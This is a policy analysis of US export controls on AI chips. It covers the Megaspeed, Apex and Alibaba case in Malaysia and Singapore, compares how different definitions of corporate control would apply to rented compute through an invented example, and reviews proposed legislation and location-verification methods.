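| Huang played down her role at Megaspeed | Singapore police | Official conclusion, followed by a warning |
| Megaspeed made false declarations about servers | Singapore police | Under investigation |
| Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get around US export controls | US investigators | Under investigation, with no reported charges |
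| Alibaba financed Megaspeed's chip purchases | Culper Research | Allegation, partly supported by Megaspeed's records |

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips, and promises to use every legal avenue to protect its rights. Alibaba's denial could be true even with very large rentals, because a chip that stays in a Malaysian data centre has not gone to an unauthorised place. The 2024 and 2025 rules left largely open whether the chip's user was authorised.

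Megaspeed's Australian subsidiary is not among the seven companies, so it stays outside the listing while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

### A supplier with a listed shareholder

Aivres Systems, the server maker that took the July 2025 order, is a California company with ownership ties to Inspur. Inspur is one of China's largest server makers, and the United States blacklisted it in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. Speedmatrix's largest recorded orders from Aivres total about $2.5 billion, if none overlap.

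Here the listed company has a stake in the seller, while most ownership checks concern the buyer. The stake in Aivres could bring Inspur part of the profit from a sale, but it would not let Inspur use the servers once they were in Malaysia. Unlike in the Apex case, the risk is that a listed shareholder might benefit from American technology sales, or that the seller might have less reason to question a suspicious customer.

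The Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres, however much of it Inspur owned, because the rule applied to foreign companies. The headquarters test might cover some of Aivres's exports, since it can apply when an intermediary has a Chinese ultimate parent. That depends on whether Inspur's stake makes Inspur a parent of Aivres. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company, according to AsiaOne.

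### Chinese companies in Singapore

Some Chinese companies have set up offices in Singapore or moved their legal home there to reduce their exposure to tension between China and the United States, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing". This can be lawful and have little to do with chips. A company with customers across Southeast Asia may want managers close to them, and foreign investors may prefer contracts under Singapore law. Apex's registered address is in a building leased by Alibaba and its Southeast Asian shopping business, Lazada, which has an obvious reason to be in the region.

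The legal effect depends on which part of the corporate structure changes. The headquarters test covers Apex because it is a new subsidiary whose parent stayed in China. Megaspeed apparently began as part of a Chinese group and then passed to separate owners, so tracing its registered shareholders leads first to Swiftdata in Singapore.

Huang's location could have changed the answer. The Ministry of Home Affairs says she was not based in Singapore, although she was chief executive of a Singapore company. Megaspeed was a Singapore company if the test is where it had its registered office. But if a company's headquarters is where its top manager works, Megaspeed's may have been elsewhere, perhaps in Hong Kong, which the chip rules count as part of China.

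Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and a Chinese company breaks no Singapore law by openly registering and renting chips there. Singapore does prosecute fraud. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences that included false representation in buying servers. If a company lies to a supplier about where servers will go, the people responsible may face up to 20 years in prison.

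### When each test would have worked

The table shows how the three tests apply to these arrangements. For the control test, the assumed rule restricts companies directed by someone based in China, whether or not that person is on a list.

| Arrangement | 50 percent rule | Control test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Le Limited owns Megaspeed, March to November 2023 | No, because BIS had not listed Huang | Yes, from March 2023 | Not in force until 17 November 2023 |
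| Swiftdata owns Megaspeed, from November 2023 | No, until BIS listed Swiftdata in November 2026 | Yes, for as long as Huang directed the company, if a supplier could prove it | Only if Huang's place of work counted as the headquarters |
| Apex rents chips from Megaspeed | Only if BIS had listed Alibaba | Yes for Apex as a customer, if the rule covered rentals | From November 2026, above the computing threshold |
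| Apex pays in advance and takes security | No, because Apex owns no shares | Possibly from June 2024, depending on the contracts | Only if Apex was the real purchaser or took the chips |
| Aivres sells servers to Speedmatrix | No, because Aivres is American | Only if Inspur directs Aivres | Possibly from November 2023, if Inspur is the ultimate parent |

The control test has the earliest dates, but these are when the facts would have met the test, and nobody could have shown that at the time. A supplier checking Megaspeed in early 2024 would have seen a Singaporean director and a Singaporean parent company. Singapore police first interviewed Huang in June 2025, and the government published its conclusion about her role in November 2026.

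The pledge to Apex was easier to document. Reporters found it in Malaysian corporate records, and it dates from more than two years before the listing. A supplier that checked Speedmatrix's secured creditors as well as its shareholders could have found an Alibaba subsidiary among the creditors and asked who would use the chips.

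## How the candidate definitions of control would work for AI compute

A supplier that found Apex's pledge over Speedmatrix would still have needed a rule for deciding whether the pledge mattered. Even when every fact is known, a company can count as controlled under one candidate definition but not under another.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a Malaysian operator owns 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips, their building and the equipment cost $40 million. The operator's shareholders put in $10 million, and a Malaysian bank lent it another $10 million. The operator's largest customer, a technology firm headquartered in Beijing, paid the other $20 million in advance.

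The Beijing firm also owns 30 percent of the operator. A Singaporean founder owns 51 percent and a Singapore fund owns 19 percent, and both bought their shares with loans from the firm. The firm's rental contract gives it 80 percent of the computing capacity, or 800 chips. If the operator fails to provide the capacity, the firm can claim the equipment.

The firm is registered as owning less than a third of the company, but it supplied $30 million of the $40 million, or 75 percent. It paid $3 million for its own shares, lent $7 million to the other two shareholders and prepaid $20 million.

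Real arrangements can involve even more parties. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

### Results under five tests

The 50 percent test applies only if an owner is listed, so this section assumes that the firm is on the Entity List and that the Affiliates Rule is back in force. The next three tests restrict operators with Chinese owners or managers, listed or not. The 25 percent test also has a 15 percent debt limit, as in the 2025 tax law. The use test is the one in the November 2026 remote-access rule.

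| Test | Is the operator covered? | Deciding fact | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent with aggregation | No, only 30 percent counts | Who owns the operator and the fund | Company registry, fund manager |
| 25 percent with a debt limit | Yes, the firm has 30 percent | Who owns the operator | Company registry |
| Control | Probably | What the firm can demand under the loans | Founder, fund, firm |
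| Ultimate parent's headquarters | No, if a parent needs a majority | Who can direct the operator, and from where | Founder, firm |
| Actual use | Yes, 800 H100s come to 12.7 million TPP | Who uses how many chips | Operator, firm |

Whether the firm controls the operator depends on the loan agreements. If the firm can demand its money back at any time and take the founder's shares when he cannot pay, he has a strong reason to vote as it wishes. If he has ten years to repay and the firm has no claim on his shares, he can use his 51 percent to outvote the firm and the fund together. The loans might also require the founder and the fund to hand over their dividends until they have repaid the firm. The firm would then receive all of the operator's dividends, although it owns only 30 percent.

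The operator has no parent company under a majority definition, because the founder is a person. If the power to direct the business were enough to make a company its parent, whether the operator has one would depend on the same loan agreements as the control test. BIS would need to choose the definition carefully because, according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also uses the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters to decide how chip factories may show that a designer's chips are not meant for data centres.

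A test of control is useful only if the person applying it can find out the fact it depends on. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers and had asked Washington for the names of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). In the constructed example, a list of importers would give Malaysia the operator's name but would not show that a Beijing firm was using four fifths of the chips. Only the operator and the firm would know that.

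### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact in the example and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| The firm also owns 60 percent of the fund | None. The stake that counts under the 50 percent test rises to 49 percent |
| The founder sells the firm 20 percent of the operator | The 50 percent test now covers the operator, because the firm has exactly half |
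| The founder secretly holds his shares for the firm | Every test covers the operator, if someone proves the arrangement |
| The founder borrowed from an independent bank | The control result becomes doubtful |
| The firm sells 6 percent of the operator to an independent investor | The 25 percent test covers the operator only if the prepayment counts as debt |
| The firm rents 75 percent of capacity | The use test no longer covers the operator, because 750 H100s come to 11.9 million TPP |
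| The firm uses the chips only to recommend products | The use test no longer covers the operator, because of the recommender exception |
| An unrelated American company rents the 800 chips | The use test no longer covers the operator |

A small change in ownership can change the result of the 50 percent test without affecting who uses the chips. If the firm owned 60 percent of the fund and then bought 1 percent of the operator from the founder, the stake that counts would rise from 49 to 50 percent and the operator would be covered, even though the firm would still be renting the same 800 chips.

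The use test has an equally sharp cutoff. If the firm gives up 50 of its 800 chips, it falls outside the rule but loses only about 6 percent of its computing power. It could then rent another 750 chips from an operator whose data centre has no link to this one.

An ownership test covers too much in the case of the American customer. The Beijing firm no longer uses any of the chips, but the 25 percent test still restricts the operator. BIS says the aim of the November rule is to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. For that aim, the firm's 30 percent stake matters mainly because the firm may get the chips later, and the operator would need a licence then anyway, since the change in use would count as a transfer.

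Under any of the definitions, this operator needs a licence to receive new chips, because it is in Malaysia and neither it nor any parent is based in the United States. BIS could therefore ask for the founder's loan agreement before the chips arrived, much as CFIUS examines an investment in advance. If the operator were in Japan, it would not need that licence, and its supplier would have to apply the tests itself.

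### What the bills in Congress would change

Congress has considered two bills on these problems, and neither contains a definition of who controls a company.

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate access to a controlled item "by a foreign person through a network connection". It would apply when the person is in a different location from the item and the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it then went to the Senate banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

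The bill would fill a legal gap left by the November rule. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote computing without fully overturning it. BIS's main option against an operator that already has its chips and its Chinese customer is to threaten to restrict future supplies. Under the bill, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. It could also bring cases against both American and foreign companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

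But "foreign person" does not closely match the customers that worry Congress. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, says the danger comes from users in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill's wording would also cover a Japanese carmaker, and only the Secretary's decisions about risk would narrow it. The wording might also miss a Chinese firm that rents compute through a Delaware subsidiary, because US export law generally does not treat a company incorporated in the United States as foreign. To reach that firm, BIS would need a rule about parent companies or evidence that the people logging in were abroad.

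As first written, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of enactment. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a softer version to the annual defence bill. This version would give the Commerce Department a year and let it accept audits or written attestations instead of location signals. In mid-November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for their own defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

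Huizenga's amendment applies the idea of control to machines rather than companies. An American company that attests to the location of its chips must have "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of them, and must operate, repair and dispose of them. This is close to physical custody, so the operator in the constructed example could pass an audit with all 1,000 chips in their racks while the firm in Beijing used 800 of them.

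The amendment comes close to dealing with rented chips in two places. The Commerce Department would have to study ways to detect whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. The department could also verify who owns each exported chip and keep a record of its location and "current end-user", a term the amendment does not define. If it means whoever rents the chip, the record would contain the information needed to apply a use test. If it means the company that took delivery, the record would again show only the Malaysian operator.

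### Objections from chip makers and host governments

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the group, privately told him the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, but Nvidia could easily have contradicted him.

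Nvidia has publicly objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act explicitly forbids such mechanisms. That overstates the protection, at least in Huizenga's version, which provides only that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch and leaves the Secretary's other legal powers unchanged. Even so, the act itself would not require Nvidia to build a kill switch.

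Malaysia has objected mainly to being asked to enforce rules without the information to do so. Johari said that data centres should comply with the new American restrictions (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). His government asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). A few days earlier, he had said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Such a law could give the government the usage records it lacks.

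The cost to Malaysia could be large. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites bankers who said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled. That was on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, so lenders were reacting to a smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls. A clear definition, even a strict one, might bring some lenders back because they could work out which projects it covered.

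BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the computing threshold and how to add sites together. Companies and governments could also propose ways to make the ownership and use tests harder to avoid.

### Presumptions and recent share sales

BIS could presume that a Chinese company controls an operator if it supplied more than half of the operator's money, and let the operator prove otherwise. In the example, the firm supplied 75 percent, so the founder would have to produce the loan agreement, which BIS might never obtain on its own.

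To rebut a presumption, an honest operator with complicated finances must pay lawyers and wait for a decision. Each month of waiting with 800 chips idle would waste 576,000 chip-hours. A dishonest operator would try to rebut it with misleading documents. For example, the founder and the firm could sign a loan agreement that gives the firm no influence, and a private letter that gives it back. BIS should therefore give more weight to evidence that they cannot easily create afterwards, such as bank transfers and emails from before the dispute. It could also let the founder clear himself by refinancing the loan with an independent bank, which would remove the firm's influence over him.

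Reviewing recent share sales could establish control without any evidence about who gives orders. Suppose the founder bought his 51 percent from the firm last year. A rule that counted shares as the seller's for two years after a sale would put the firm at 81 percent, enough to meet the 50 percent test.

Such a rule also hurts real buyers. If a Malaysian investor bought out the firm with its own money, the operator would stay under restrictions for two years, so the investor would pay less for the shares or refuse to buy them, even though regulators want this kind of sale. An exception for buyers who are unrelated to the seller and use their own money would solve most of the problem, but BIS would then have to check where the money came from.

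A firm can avoid the review by waiting out the two years. Waiting is a bigger disadvantage with AI chips than with most goods, because newer chips are so much faster. It is easier to have the founder hold 51 percent from the day he registers the company, so there is no sale to review.

### Loans, deposits and long rentals

An ownership test could also count debt, but the drafters would need to decide whose debt counts and what kind. In the example, the operator owes its bank $10 million and has received a $20 million prepayment from the firm. If the prepayment is debt, the firm holds two thirds of the operator's debt, far above the 15 percent limit. If it is only payment for a future service, the firm holds none. The $7 million the firm lent to the founder and the fund does not count either way, because the operator does not owe that money.

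A better rule would add up all the money a Chinese company has supplied, including loans to shareholders, guarantees of bank loans and rent paid more than, say, six months in advance. It would also count a long-term rental of most of an operator's capacity as a tie on its own, because an operator that loses 80 percent of its business may not survive.

This would make borrowing harder for everyone. A bank lending to a Malaysian data centre might have to show that none of its money came from a Chinese customer of the project, much as lenders must now certify their status under the 2025 tax law. The rule could also cover operators whose Chinese customers paid early for ordinary commercial reasons and used too little computing power to need a licence.

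If a definition of control counts financing, a firm would probably route its money to the operator through a bank. The firm deposits $20 million with a bank in a third country, and the bank lends the operator the same amount with the deposit as collateral. The operator's accounts then show a loan from the bank, not from the firm. A firm could also avoid a limit on long contracts by signing a new one each month, so regulators would have to count expected renewals. They could base this on past renewals, since a customer that has renewed a monthly contract eleven times in a row has in practice rented the chips for a year.

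### Repeated checks and safe harbours

If an operator checks only once a year, the firm in the example could rent 700 H100s on the day of the check and 800 for most of the year. Surprise checks work better, especially when they are frequent. If a customer is over the limit for 30 days a year, one check on a random day has an 8 percent chance of catching it, while a check on a random day each month has about a 64 percent chance of catching it at least once during the year.

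Monitoring computing power constantly need not cost much, because the operator's own software assigns the chips. That software can send an alert when one corporate group's total passes 10 million TPP, well before the group reaches the limit. Rechecking ownership costs more, because the operator has to get the information from outside its own systems. A sensible compromise would be to require a new check after a change such as a new shareholder, a new lender or a payment from an unfamiliar company. A customer could try to avoid the alert by opening accounts in different names, so the operator would also need to compare who pays for each account.

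A safe harbour would protect an operator from penalties if it had done the required checks but a customer deceived it. Careful operators would then have less reason to turn away every customer with a Chinese shareholder. The November rule includes a similar exemption for American companies, which avoid the five-country licence requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). But a careful Malaysian operator cannot qualify by filing the same reports.

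Extending the protection to foreign operators would require BIS to audit them, because otherwise an operator could collect signed forms and ignore what it knew. The protection should also exclude rentals to an operator's own shareholders and lenders. The founder in the example knows who financed him, and a signed form from the firm should not excuse him. A firm could respond by renting through a reseller it owns no shares in, so a protected operator should have to find out who the reseller's large customers are.

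### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Location checks can use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored in the chip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. For a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but he cannot speed up the signal. To make the chip look closer, he would have to copy its secret key and answer from a computer near the server.

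Huizenga's amendment allows such checks to use software alone. This keeps the cost down and might allow checks on existing chips, but software is easier to tamper with than hardware. On-site audits avoid this problem, though inspectors have to visit every building and a smuggler may have time to borrow similar machines for the day.

Location checks do not reveal who is renting the chips, because the reply takes the same time whether the customer is a Malaysian hospital or the firm in Beijing. The checks would help to detect smuggling from the example's data centre, but would do nothing about the 800 chips that the firm uses without moving them.

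Operators would have to report how many chips each corporate group can use and for how long. They would not have to read customers' data, but even the totals are commercially sensitive, because a sudden rise may show that a company is training a new model. The recommender exception is harder to police. An operator can see how heavily chips exchange data, and they do so constantly while training a large AI model. But training a large recommender system can also produce heavy traffic, so such traffic is only a reason to ask the customer for more evidence.

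Usage reports would also have to go to someone who can combine them. If the Beijing firm rents 750 H100s from each of two unrelated operators, each reports a customer below the limit. Malaysia could add the two figures under its proposed monitoring law if both operators were there. If one were in Thailand, the two governments would have to share their records. Otherwise, BIS would have to collect reports from both operators and decide whether the limit applies to a data centre or to the customer.
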